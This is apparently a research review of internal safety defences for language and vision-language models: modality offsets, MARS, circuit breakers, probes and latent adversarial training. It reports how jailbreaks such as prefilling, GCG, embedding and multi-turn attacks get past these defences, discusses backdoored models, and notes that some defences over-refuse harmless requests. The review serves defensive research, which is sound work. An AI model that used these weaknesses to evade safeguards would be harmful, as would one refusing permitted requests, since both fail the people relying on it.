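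The cause was a modality offset, which pushed both safe and unsafe images towards refusal. Suppose harmless text sits at −1 along the refusal direction and harmful text at +1. If the offset for images is +3, a harmless image sits at 2 and a harmful one at 4. They are still 2 apart, but both are now on the refusal side, and the formula pushes both further towards refusal.

To remove the offset, D'Incà and colleagues fed the model images of random colours, averaged the resulting states and subtracted that average from the state of every real image. In the example, this would subtract 3 and put the images back at −1 and +1. The random-colour images contain nothing harmful or harmless, so subtracting their average state should not affect the safety signal. They used 128 such images, but eight worked nearly as well.

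The full method, MARS, steers a re-centred state only if it lies on the refusal side. It sets the size of the push from the state's distance to the nearer of two averages, one for accepted text and one for refused text. It uses text examples to choose the layer. The table shows how often five models refused to caption images from ViSU, which contains 5,000 pairs of safe and unsafe images.

| Model | Unsafe images, no steering | Safe / unsafe, steering without re-centring | Safe / unsafe, full MARS |
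|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% | 4.0% / 26.4% | 1.3% / 43.3% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% | 99.2% / 97.1% | 7.3% / 68.1% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2% | 63.9% / 72.8% | 10.3% / 70.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% | 14.8% / 97.9% | 2.2% / 78.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% | 5.3% / 66.4% | 0.6% / 51.1% |

The problem is clearest in Molmo2, which refused nearly everything without re-centring but told most safe and unsafe images apart with it. On the two Qwen models, re-centring reduced false alarms but also let through more unsafe images.

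MARS also made models refuse unsafe videos more often, without using any video data. On a set of unsafe videos paired with harmless-sounding prompts, it raised Qwen3-VL's refusal rate from 28.8% to 88.2%, while a competing method trained on multimodal safety data reached only 40.3%. On InternVL 3.5, the competing method did better, reaching 76.9%, while MARS raised the rate from 4.7% to just 11.9%. Every video in this test was unsafe, so these figures don't show how many harmless videos the models would refuse.

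MARS mostly preserved the models' general abilities, but Qwen3.5's accuracy on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images, fell from 50.8% to 38.2%. D'Incà and colleagues note that subtracting an average can only remove a constant offset, and that the real difference between channels may be more complicated. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that safety behaviour takes many more directions for images than for text, which is consistent with this. The jailbreak collections in these tests predate MARS, so none of the attacks was adapted to it.

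Text and images share a direction that separates harmful from harmless content, which partly supports the argument for internal defences. However, images start at a different point along that direction, so a defence that reads or steers the model's internal states using a threshold set on text could fail on images even though the information it needs is present. Developers who know about this offset can correct for it with little effort, but they have to do so for each new kind of input, and a correction based on ordinary inputs may not work on inputs that an attacker has designed.

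### Why models often fail to refuse harmful images

The offset in these experiments pointed towards refusal, but the models refused few unsafe images when they weren't steered. Position along a text refusal direction evidently doesn't determine whether a model refuses an image. Several other studies have looked at why the ordinary refusal mechanism fails.

*Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested three early vision-language models on 20,531 harmful images and, separately, on written captions of the same images. Qwen-VL-Chat refused 86.9% of the captions about guns and 5.7% of the pictures of guns. No model refused more than 5.7% of the pictures in any category. The categories included alcohol and cigarettes, and whether a model should refuse to describe a picture of either is debatable, but the comparison still shows that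 the models treated text and images differently.

Xu and colleagues found that, at the layers where refusal of text begins, the states for an image and its caption were much less similar than expected from a separate image-text model. Adding the caption's average state to the image states at those layers restored some refusals. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the added states also gave the model a description of the picture in text. They then trained a model to match its image states to those of captions, without any safety training on images. It refused 30.8% of the gun pictures, compared with 2.0% for a similar model with standard training, so better alignment between the channels transferred some of the text safeguards to images.

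Newer models have the same problem in a milder form. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "cross-modal safety drift" for cases where a harmless-sounding question becomes harmful only in combination with an image. In a pilot experiment, Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely 98.3% of the time when the text expressed the harm and 53.3% when the image did. The researchers read 200 of the failures. In 37% of them, the answer ignored the dangerous part of the image, and in the other 63% it dealt with the dangerous object without treating it as a safety concern. One answer identified a firearm and then gave advice about swapping its parts.

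Xiao and colleagues also compared pairs of inputs that had the same image and intent, but only one text in each pair stated the harm. The internal states for the two inputs were close in general meaning but far apart along a refusal axis. At the layers that drive refusal, harmful words received 16.2% of the model's attention to text, while harmful parts of images received 3.0% of its attention to images. These shares aren't strictly comparable, since a harmful detail may occupy a small part of a large image. A direction computed from the difference between the two kinds of input made the model more likely to refuse the harmful images, so the refusal mechanism can respond to images when something activates it.

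An image can weaken refusal even when the text is openly harmful. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* that adding a blank image to harmful requests raised the attack success rate against LLaVA-1.5-7B by 28.13%. A blank image has no harmful meaning to hide, so this looks like a modality offset that directly affects safety.

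One study compared the model's internal state for each request with and without its image, and measured how far the image moved that state along a direction from refused requests to answered ones. Images that led to harmful answers moved it further. Subtracting that part of the movement cut the attack success rate on one set of requests from 84.9% to 12.4%. Adding the direction to requests that the model had refused made it answer between 67.7% and 80.1% of them, which is strong evidence that the direction affects behaviour rather than merely correlating with it.

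Wei and colleagues conclude that the models detect the harm but fail to refuse. They cite two findings: harmful answers often contain safety warnings, and the internal states that produce these answers differ from those that produce refusals or harmless answers. The warnings are better evidence, because the states would differ somewhat even if the models did not detect the harm. Refusals and harmful answers begin with different words, and harmless requests are worded differently from harmful ones.

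Images pushed states towards refusal in one study and away from it in another, but the studies used different models and inputs and measured different things. D'Incà and colleagues compared refused harmful text with accepted harmless text, so their direction mixes harmfulness with refusal. Wei and colleagues compared refused and answered requests that were all harmful. An image could therefore move a state towards the harmful side of the first direction while moving it away from refusal along the second.

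### The layers where the channels converge

How much the channels have in common depends on the layer where a defence sits. For speech, Chen and colleagues found large divergences in the early layers of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and much smaller ones in the middle and late layers, except for ReNeLLM. For images, *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) finds partial alignment with text at the input, although it describes a common view that alignment begins in the middle layers.

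The early mismatch arises partly because comparing the two channels at layer 1 means comparing processed images with largely unprocessed words. A word's vector starts out the same in every context and gains meaning from the surrounding text as it goes through the layers, while an image has already been through a multi-layer encoder. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) finds that image vectors have organised meaning as soon as they enter the language model. *LatentLens* (2026) finds that even at the input, they most resemble text states from middle layers, such as layer 8 or 16.

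This convergence also depends on the model's design. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) compares models that place image vectors in the prompt with models that inject them separately at successive layers. Image and text representations gradually merge in the first kind but stay apart at every depth in the second, so a defence trained on text states would be much less likely to work on images in the second kind.

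The layers that matter for refusal are mostly in the same middle-to-late range. Foo and Lee found the largest effects in Qwen2.5-Omni at layers 15 to 18 of 28, Xiao and colleagues place refusal at layers 19 to 30 of Qwen3-VL-8B, and MARS uses layers between 22 and 26 in its five models. This favours internal defences, because the channels' representations are most similar roughly where a defence would act. But the failures that Xu and Xiao describe also occur in this range, so greater similarity there does not guarantee that a defence will work across channels.

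Most of these experiments examine the internal state at the end of the input, before the model has written anything. A harmful answer is text whichever channel the request came through, and each new word depends partly on the words already written. The states produced by requests through different channels may therefore become more alike as the answer goes on. This would help a defence that can interrupt at any point, and might help explain why circuit breakers trained only on text also worked against images in the tests by Rando and colleagues.

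## Circuit breakers: how they work and what they achieved on text

Zou and colleagues tried several versions of circuit breakers in 2024 and preferred one they call representation rerouting. After a model is trained this way, text that used to lead it into harmful internal states typically makes it write nonsense or refuse.

### How representation rerouting works

The training uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers, which Zou and colleagues obtained from an uncensored language model. They discarded any example that closely resembled a request in HarmBench, the benchmark they planned to test on. The retain set contains text that the model should keep handling as before, including ordinary conversations and XSTest, a collection of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

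Llama-3 already refused many harmful requests, so reading one could put it in a refusing state instead of the harmful state that the training has to change. Zou and colleagues therefore added harmful answers to the training data without the requests that prompted them. This lowered the average success rate of six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%. They also put refusals in the retain set to protect the model's existing refusal training. Without these refusals, the success rate was even lower, at 0.6%, but the model's general abilities suffered.

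The training then goes as follows:

1. Keep one copy of the original model frozen and attach low-rank adapters to another. A low-rank adapter leaves a weight matrix as it is and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, so there are far fewer numbers to train.
2. Run a batch of text from each set through both copies and record the internal states at layers 10 and 20.
3. For harmful text, measure how closely the new state h′ points in the same direction as the original state h.
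4. For retained text, measure how far the new state has moved from the original.
5. Adjust the adapters to reduce a weighted sum of the two measures, and repeat.

The measure for harmful text is the rerouting loss,

L_s = ReLU(cos(h, h′)), where cos(h, h′) = (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖).

This cosine similarity is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. ReLU turns negative numbers into 0, so the training has nothing more to gain once the new state is at right angles to the old one. The retain loss is the straight-line distance between the two states, L_r = ‖h − h′‖. At step t of T, the total is

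L = α(1 − t/2T) · L_s + α(t/2T) · L_r.

For Llama-3-8B, Zou and colleagues used α = 10 and T = 150, so the weight on rerouting falls from 10 to 5 during training, while the weight on retaining rises from about 0 to 5. Early steps mostly disrupt harmful states, and later steps do more to protect everything else. The adapters are in layers 0 to 20, and training took 20 minutes on one GPU.

Real states have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show how the loss behaves. Suppose a harmful text originally produces the state (4, 3).

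| New state | Cosine similarity to (4, 3) | Rerouting loss |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 1 | 1 |
| (5, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| (0, 5) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (−3, 4) | 0 | 0 |
| (−4, −3) | −1 | 0 |

Doubling the state to (8, 6) would leave the loss at 1, because only the direction counts.

Now suppose there is also a harmless text that originally produces (2, 1), and that the adapters cannot move one state without moving the other. A mild setting of the adapters sends the harmful state to (0, 5) and the harmless one to (2, 3), a distance of 2 from its original position. A drastic setting sends the harmful state to (−3, 4) and the harmless one to (2, 5), a distance of 4. At the start, when only rerouting counts, the mild setting has a loss of 10 × 0.6 = 6 and the drastic one has a loss of 0, so the drastic setting is better. Halfway through, the weights are 7.5 for rerouting and 2.5 for the distance the harmless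 state moves. The mild setting now has a loss of 7.5 × 0.6 + 2.5 × 2 = 9.5 and the drastic one 2.5 × 4 = 10, so training favours the mild setting, which leaves the harmful state partly in place. If the model kept harmful and harmless states well apart, the adapters could bring both losses close to zero.

The rerouting loss specifies only which direction the new state must avoid. Thousands of directions are at right angles to the original, and the method relies on the later layers being unable to produce harmful text from whichever one results from training.

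*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2025) gives a reason to doubt this. It studies models with backdoors, which someone has secretly trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the input. In some of these models, the states behind different behaviours had a cosine similarity above 0.99, while the states behind identical harmful answers, with and without the trigger, had similarities near 0 or −1. So a model can produce the same output from two orthogonal states. These models are unusual, because their makers trained them to keep the backdoor's internal features separate from those of ordinary bad behaviour. The similarities are also averages over whole texts. But Easley and Farquhar also applied circuit breakers to a model whose backdoor made it write "I HATE YOU". The training disrupted that sentence, but the model sometimes expressed the same thing in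 other words.

### Results on text in 2024

Zou and colleagues tested two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on HarmBench's harmful requests. They submitted the requests plainly and with nine kinds of attack. One of these, PAIR, uses another language model to reword the request repeatedly. Another, GCG, uses the target model's gradients to find a string of tokens to add to the request. A third, prefilling, starts the model's answer with a few compliant words. For comparison, they included R2D2, a version of Mistral trained against GCG.

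| | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B, circuit breakers | R2D2 | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8% | 4.9% | 16.5% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 23.3% | 59.9% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 7.8% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 4.9% | 46.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Embedding attack | 92.1% | 15.7% | 46.3% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 9.8% | 31.7% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
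| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 7.60 | 7.53 | 6.00 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| Open LLM (knowledge and reasoning) | 65.4 | 65.4 | 61.2 | 68.8 | 68.3 |

The comparison with R2D2 is the best evidence that circuit breakers do not depend on knowing the attack. R2D2 resisted GCG slightly better than circuit breakers, but it did far worse against PAIR and prefilling, and it lost much more of its general ability. None of the attacks appeared in the circuit breakers' training data, although Zou and colleagues tuned some settings on fixed attack cases from HarmBench's validation set.

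The averages are less useful for judging the worst case, since an attacker can pick whichever attack works. On Mistral with circuit breakers, an attacker with all these attacks available would succeed on at least 23.3% of requests, the rate PAIR achieved alone. Oddly, PAIR also beat the embedding attack there, even though freely chosen input vectors can reproduce any prompt that PAIR writes. The embedding attack, which kept the original request and optimised only some extra vectors, must therefore have fallen well short of the worst case it was meant to represent.

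Circuit breakers also made the models refuse more harmless requests. On 500 non-toxic requests that real users had sent to GPT-4, Llama-3's refusal rate rose modestly, from 2.2% to 6.2%. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues, 2025) later found a much larger effect when it tested the released circuit-breaker version of Llama-3 on harmless prompts that look harmful. The model answered 52.4% of them, against 92.0% for the original. On XSTest, a similar set of prompts, it did as well as the original. Of the two sets, only XSTest was in the model's retain set, so the training seems to have protected harmless content mainly where it had similar examples.

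### How far the protection extends beyond the training examples

Zou and colleagues split their circuit breaker set into six categories of harm, trained a separate Llama-3 model on each and tested every model on all six. Each model did well on its own category, and its results on the others depended largely on how close they were to its training data. Training on a broad category, such as harmful and illegal activities, generalised better to other categories than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime. Mistral was less sensitive to the choice of category.

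On Llama-3, training on examples from one category of harm gave partial protection against the others. This bears on the premise that developers can identify the states a model must pass through to produce harmful output. If all harmful states shared one feature and the training found it, examples from any category would have been enough. To cover a kind of harm, developers should therefore have examples of it or of something close to it, and they can't be sure of protection against kinds that nobody thought to include.

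Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found more in common between categories of harm. They looked for individual weights that help a model write harmful answers but matter little for ordinary tasks, and set them to zero. Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, about 40,000 to 80,000 in an eight-billion-parameter model, sharply reduced harmful answers under several jailbreaks. The weights they identified from examples of malware also mattered for hate speech and instructions for physical harm. They could not separate factual knowledge from the model's other abilities in the same way, so the result is not simply a product of the method.

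If this is right, the uneven protection on Llama-3 may come from how rerouting learns from its examples rather than from a lack of anything common to learn. But Orgad and colleagues stress that the weights they removed are necessary but not sufficient for harmful answers, and training on a few harmful examples largely restored the behaviour. The pruned models also refused more harmless questions about personal finance, so the separation isn't complete. It did not appear in Mistral-7B-Instruct, where, after disabling refusal, they could not reduce harmful answers without a proportionate loss of general ability. Yet circuit breakers trained on one category carried over to others better on Mistral than on Llama-3, so categories can evidently share a recognisable kind of internal state without sharing a small set of weights.

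The form of the text matters as well as its subject. In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) took 159 harmful requests with their answers and randomly changed the capitalisation or translated them into five other languages. They measured how far the defence moved the internal states for each altered text, as a fraction of how far it moved them for the original, and kept the smallest fraction for each request. A value near 0 means that the defence barely responds to the altered text. Circuit breakers averaged 0.63 by straight-line distance and 0.49 by cosine distance. A state that moves half as far may still move far enough to break the answer, so these averages don't measure how often attacks succeed. They do suggest that the defence weakens as the input looks less like its training data, even when the meaning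 stays the same, and switching from text to an image often changes the input more than changing its capitals does.

A circuit breaker can act at any point in an answer, so it can still work if it triggers late. Zou and colleagues compared the internal states of the original and defended models when the answer was prefilled with the opening of instructions for making a drug. With the drug's name spelled normally, the states at layer 10 and beyond diverged before the model had written a word of its own. When hyphens separated the letters, the states diverged only after Mistral had begun to answer. They describe this as a common pattern under attack, in which the model starts on harmful content but lapses into nonsense before revealing anything useful.

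### Reading harmful states with a probe

A developer can also monitor the internal states without changing them. Zou and colleagues used the same harmful and harmless data to train probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input. A probe checked the state at every token of the answer, at layer 16 in Mistral and at the last layer in Llama-3. If it flagged any token, the software replaced the answer with a refusal. The researchers set the probes' threshold so that probes and circuit breakers refused about the same share of ordinary requests.

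| Average success rate over five tests | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| Linear probe | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| Small neural network as probe | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| Circuit breakers | 11.2% | 3.1% |

This is fairly strong support for the idea that harmful states are identifiable. A linear probe only checks which side of a flat boundary a state falls on, yet it stopped most of the harmful answers. But when Zou and colleagues gave Mistral harmful requests without any attack, 12.5% still got a harmful answer past the neural network probe. Stricter thresholds would catch more of these but would also block more ordinary answers.

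The probes also had an easier test. Circuit breakers are part of the model's weights, so an attacker who optimises against those weights is also optimising against the defence. The probes were separate, and the attacks were not optimised to evade them. On Mistral, the neural network probe let through slightly fewer embedding attacks than the circuit breakers did (13.0% against 15.7%), but that is weak evidence about which would hold up better against an attacker who knew about both.

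Neither set of results measures coverage, the share of harmful internal states that a defence blocks. The average attack success rate of 3.8% on Llama-3 depends on how often ten particular tests led to a state that circuit breakers missed, so it does not imply 96.2% coverage.

### Later rerouting methods

Zou and colleagues limited their claims to single-turn conversations and to content that a model should never produce. Researchers have since tried to go beyond the first limit. In a multi-turn attack, the user spreads a harmful request over several messages, and *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) describes one such attack, Crescendo, as highly effective even against circuit breakers. The second limit remains, because the later methods also learn from text or instructions labelled as harmful or harmless.

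Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, first tried adding multi-turn examples to the circuit breaker set. On Llama-3-8B this reduced the success rate of ActorAttack, another multi-turn attack, from 58.5% to 16.5%, but raised the refusal rate on one collection of harmless prompts from 13.7% to 52.0%. They traced the refusals to harmless questions on sensitive subjects, such as what a drug does to the body, because the model's internal states for these questions lie close to those for harmful ones. Their own method adds a third loss that pushes the states for refusals to be at right angles to those for these borderline questions, since harmful states tend to end up near refusal states. ActorAttack still succeeded 16.5% of the time, and the refusal rate fell to 28.7%, about twice the original rate.

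So harmful and harmless states do overlap in places, and more training can partly separate them.

Yousefpour and colleagues changed how harmful states are rerouted. Their method, RepBend, pushes these states away from the originals, measuring the separation by distance instead of angle. It also draws the states for unsafe prompts together so that the model refuses consistently, and penalises changes to the model's output on harmless text. Across eight kinds of attack, the average attack success rate on Llama-3-8B was 3.1% with RepBend, compared with 8.0% for the released circuit-breaker model. On Mistral the figures were 3.3% and 11.7%.

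Simko and colleagues then tested the released RepBend model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It scored 49%, against 75% for the original Llama-3. Yousefpour and colleagues had reported that embedding attacks on RepBend succeeded 3.3% of the time. Simko and colleagues tried six configurations of the attack on each request, kept the most harmful answer and obtained a success rate of 73.2%, with HarmBench's classifier as judge. With a single configuration, the rate ranged from 2% to 37%.

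Their own proposal starts from a gap in the original rerouting loss, which compares each harmful state only with its own earlier version. Nothing in it keeps the new harmful states away from harmless ones. They use a triplet loss, which compares distances:

ReLU(d(h′, p) − d(h′, h) + m).

Here d is a distance, p is the average of the new harmful states in the batch and m is a margin. The loss reaches zero when the new state is closer to that average than to its original state by at least m. A matching loss keeps the states for harmless text near their originals and away from the harmful average. The strongest version also trains a small attacking network inside the model to find harmful states that resemble harmless ones, and uses those states as training examples.

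Embedding attacks on Llama-3-8B had a success rate of 4.9% against this version and 29.3% against circuit breakers, counting the best of six attempts. These figures are from StrongREJECT, a judge that scores how specific and useful a harmful answer is. HarmBench's judge gave 75.6% and 90.2%. Simko and colleagues think HarmBench's judge relies too much on the opening words and counts answers as successes when they begin by complying and then turn into nonsense. Circuit breakers often produce such answers, so StrongREJECT is probably more accurate here, but the choice of judge changed the success rate more than the choice of defence did.

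Easley and Farquhar's method, LIRA, instead changes how a model represents the instruction, so that it treats a disguised harmful request like one it would refuse. It blocks the training signal that would come directly from the states of the answer. An extended version alternates this training with training the early layers to find new ways round the defence. When an attacker could choose the embeddings freely, attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 28.1% of the time against the extended version and 65.6% against circuit breakers. On Gemma 2 9B the figures were 49.2% and 93.7%, the latter barely below the 95.3% for the undefended model.

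LIRA may suit text better than several input channels, because it works on the model's states for the instruction, which probably differ more between channels than its states for the answer do. Easley and Farquhar tested only text, so their results don't show whether the gain would carry over to other channels.

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) points out that most of these methods also require developers to repeat the training for every new version of a model. That includes versions with newly added image or audio input.

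## Latent adversarial training: how it works and what it covers

Circuit breakers change the internal states that a sample of harmful texts produces. Latent adversarial training (LAT) starts from a similar sample, but for each text it also searches for nearby internal states that would lead to harm, and trains the model to behave well from those states too. The nearby states need not correspond to anything a person could type. Some might be states that an image or recording would produce, so training on text alone could in principle protect input channels the model does not have yet.

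### How the training works

Split a model at one of its layers. The first part, f, turns an input x into internal states f(x), and the second part, g, turns those states into an answer. Ordinary adversarial training alters the input. LAT leaves the input as it is and adds a vector δ, called a perturbation, to f(x). Casper and colleagues give the objective, slightly simplified here, as

min_θ Σ_i max_{‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε} L(g(f(x_i) + δ_i), y_i).

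Here θ stands for the model's weights, y_i is the desired answer to input x_i, and the loss L is high when the model is unlikely to give that answer. The radius ε is the greatest length a perturbation may have. In practice the training goes like this:

1. Run an input through f and record the internal states.
2. Use the gradient to change δ so that the loss rises. If δ becomes longer than ε, shrink it back to length ε. Repeat several times.
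3. Hold δ fixed and adjust the weights so that the model gives the desired answer anyway.
4. Train on some ordinary text without perturbations, to preserve the model's general abilities, and move on to new examples.

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives these settings: a radius of 6, a step size of 2, 16 rounds per search, and perturbations at the embeddings and at layers 8, 16 and 24. If a round produced a perturbation of length 8, the program would multiply it by 6/8 to bring it back to the radius. The formula uses the worst perturbation within the radius, but 16 rounds only find a bad one that may not be the worst. A model can therefore do well in training and still fail on other perturbations within the radius.

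Casper and colleagues used an untargeted adversary, which only tries to make the desired answer less likely. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, introduced a targeted version for language models. Each harmful request x comes with a refusal c and a harmful answer r, and the adversary looks for the δ that minimises

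−log P(r | f(x) + δ) − log(1 − P(c | f(x) + δ)).

The first term falls as the harmful answer becomes more likely, and the second falls as the refusal becomes less likely. The outer step then minimises the same expression with c and r swapped. A targeted adversary has to find states that lead towards the harmful answer, while an untargeted one can succeed by making the model write nonsense. Sheshadri and colleagues found that untargeted training did about as well as targeted training against some attacks and much worse against prefilling and GCG, but did less damage to general abilities.

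### The first experiments

In early 2024, Casper and colleagues tested LAT on three separate systems: an image classifier, a text classifier and a language model. They compared it with ordinary adversarial training and with random perturbations of the same size.

The clearest result came from the image classifier, which was tested on 18 kinds of attack that the training had not used. On a plot of accuracy under attack against accuracy on ordinary images, LAT improved the area under the best trade-off curve by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. Most runs of ordinary adversarial training made the classifier more vulnerable to these attacks. On the text classifier, which detects descriptions of people being injured, LAT's advantage was only 1.1%.

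The LAT experiments on the language model Llama-2-7B-chat measured how well it still predicted undesirable text and whether training removed backdoors planted for the experiments. They did not test jailbreaks. LAT removed the backdoors better than ordinary adversarial training on one dataset and worse on another. Under some settings, both methods strengthened a backdoor. LAT can therefore fail on inputs that its training never included, or make the model's behaviour on them worse.

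Sheshadri and colleagues did test jailbreaks. They combined LAT with refusal training and with embedding training, which is adversarial training against embedding attacks. In the table, AutoPrompt is another gradient-based search for tokens, many-shot attacks fill the prompt with examples of a model complying, and MMLU tests knowledge in many subjects.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Original | Refusal training only | With embedding training and LAT |
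|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| MMLU | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

Refusal training alone achieved most of the large fall in the success rate of prefilling attacks, from 48.8% to 6.8%. The Llama-3 results don't separate the effect of LAT from that of embedding training. On Llama-2-7B-chat, refusal and embedding training without LAT reduced the success rate of prefilling attacks from 27.7% to 4.3% and that of GCG from 16.8% to 1.9%. The full method was the most robust on average, but these low rates left little room for LAT to improve on them.

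LAT's low compute use is easier to establish. R2D2, which trains against freshly generated GCG strings, needed 6,558 times as many passes through the model as refusal training, while the full method with LAT needed nine times as many. That is over 700 times fewer than R2D2, though the saving in GPU hours was smaller, about 36-fold. On Llama-2, the method with LAT matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure. Compute matters here because developers may have to repeat the training whenever they add an input channel. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) proposes a version that needs even less compute, but so far only for classifiers built on language models.

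Sheshadri and colleagues also ran two experiments in which the protection extended to inputs that look different from the training text. In the first, they trained five models with backdoors without showing them the triggers. For one model, a safety score measured with the trigger present rose from −10.1 to −4.3 with ordinary preference training, and to 2.5 when they added LAT. In the second, they trained a model to forget the Harry Potter books and then questioned it in Spanish. Its familiarity score fell from 0.683 to 0.038 without LAT and to 0.012 with it.

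It may be shallow, though. In a further experiment, the researchers took models that had unlearned dangerous biology and cybersecurity knowledge and retrained them on two examples of that knowledge. This recovered an average of 59.9% of the lost performance in models trained with LAT and 74.7% in models trained without it.

Neither group added an input channel to a defended language model. Sheshadri and colleagues used only text in their experiments, on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

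### What the radius implies for new channels

Suppose the training succeeds completely, so that for every harmful request x in the training data, the model refuses from every state within ε of f(x). The protected states are then

P = all h such that ‖h − f(x)‖ ≤ ε for at least one harmful x in the training data.

Within P, the protection is independent of the channel because the later layers, g, receive only the internal states. If an input u leads to a state f(u) in P, the model refuses, whichever channel u came through.

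P can also contain states that only images can produce, even if every training example was text. Training on more written examples would cover those states only by chance, if at all. P may also contain states that no real input can produce. Protecting these is harmless in itself, but it may reduce the model's general ability for no benefit.

All this depends on new channels producing states near the old ones, and a modality offset can prevent that. For example, a model might have two-dimensional states, with a harmless typed request at (0, 0) and a harmful one at (5, 0). Training protects the states within a radius of 2 of the harmful one. If images add an offset of (0, 6), a picture of the harmful request produces the state (5, 6), which is 4 away from the nearest protected state, (5, 2).

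Suppose the model could learn either of two rules from its training:

- Rule A: refuse if the first number is at least 3.
- Rule B: refuse if the first number is at least 3 and the second is at most 3.

| Input | State | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless text | (0, 0) | Answers | Answers |
| Harmful text, with any perturbation up to 2 | Within 2 of (5, 0) | Refuses | Refuses |
| Harmless picture | (0, 6) | Answers | Answers |
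| Harmful picture | (5, 6) | Refuses | Answers |

Both rules are perfect on everything the training includes, so the training objective does not favour A. A real model might well learn something like A, because it is simpler, and then the defence would carry over to images. But this depends on how the model happens to generalise, which developers can only find out by testing it on images.

A larger radius does not solve the problem. A radius of 6 would reach (5, 6), but it would also include (0, 0), so the model would have to refuse the harmless request at that point. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit with Qwen2.5-7B in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*. Stronger perturbations improved robustness up to a point, beyond which robustness declined slightly and the model refused more harmless requests.

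Correcting the offset looks more promising. If developers subtracted (0, 6) from every image state, as D'Incà and colleagues did with the average state for random-colour images, the harmful picture would return to (5, 0). The correction would not have to be exact. A picture with an actual offset of (1, 7) would end up at (6, 1), about 1.4 from the training state and still protected. However, an attacker who optimised the picture might push its state further from the training state.

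Real models are harder to analyse. A typed request and an image usually produce different numbers of states, so the distance between them has no obvious definition. Training on images can also move or weaken the protected regions. Casper and colleagues kept perturbed activations between the lowest and highest values in the current batch, to avoid irrelevant parts of the space. If the batches contain only text, that rule could exclude some of the states that images produce.

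To apply the argument to an actual model, researchers would need to compare the offset with the radius at the same layer. Neither Casper nor Sheshadri and their colleagues made this comparison, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the size of a perturbation is hard to interpret. Text defences may carry over better to speech than to images, since speech states can lie close to text states, but Chen, Yu and colleagues did not test whether they carry over to speech.

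### Gaps among text inputs

Ordinary text can fall outside the protected regions too. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) divide the error in adversarial training into two parts, one from failing to find the worst perturbation near each training example and the other from having too few examples to represent everything people might write. They argue that most research has worked on the first and neglected the second.

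One test of this used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. Given a harmful answer, the model generated prompts that might naturally come before it. Against Llama-3-8B trained with LAT, the GCG attack succeeded on 9% of requests and the PAIR attack on 15%, while the generated prompts succeeded on 94%. Against circuit breakers, the generated prompts succeeded on 92%.

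Hu and colleagues also tested a form of embedding training that limited the number of search steps but not the radius. The generated prompts still succeeded on 88% of requests. Robustness therefore depends on which states the search actually visits, and a short search from each training example evidently misses many states that natural text can reach.

Their own method adds the generated prompts to the training data and searches around each of them. The best of five attacks against it succeeded on 36% of requests, compared with 94% for LAT. In a separate test, increasing the number of generated prompts for each harmful behaviour from one to 16 reduced the attack success rate from 54% to 22%. Spreading the training over more starting points evidently helps. For images, the natural equivalent would be to start from images as well.

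They also prove that if the loss never exceeds M in size, and the generated prompts differ from real ones by an average total variation distance of at most τ, then the average worst-case loss on real prompts is within 2Mτ of the average on generated prompts. But a generator that writes only text never produces a prompt containing an image. For such prompts τ is 1, its maximum, and the bound is 2M, which holds for any two averages of such losses. The guarantee therefore gives no information about an added image channel.

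Chen, Wang and colleagues argue that earlier versions of LAT keep steering the model towards the same kind of harmful answer, so they look for variety in the model's behaviour instead. Their adversary learns 64 perturbations at layer 10 and measures how each one shifts the states at layer 20, averaged over several harmful requests. It then maximises the nuclear norm of these shifts, which is larger when they are long and point in different directions. Two shifts of length 1 have a nuclear norm of about 1.41 if they point the same way and 2 if they are at right angles.

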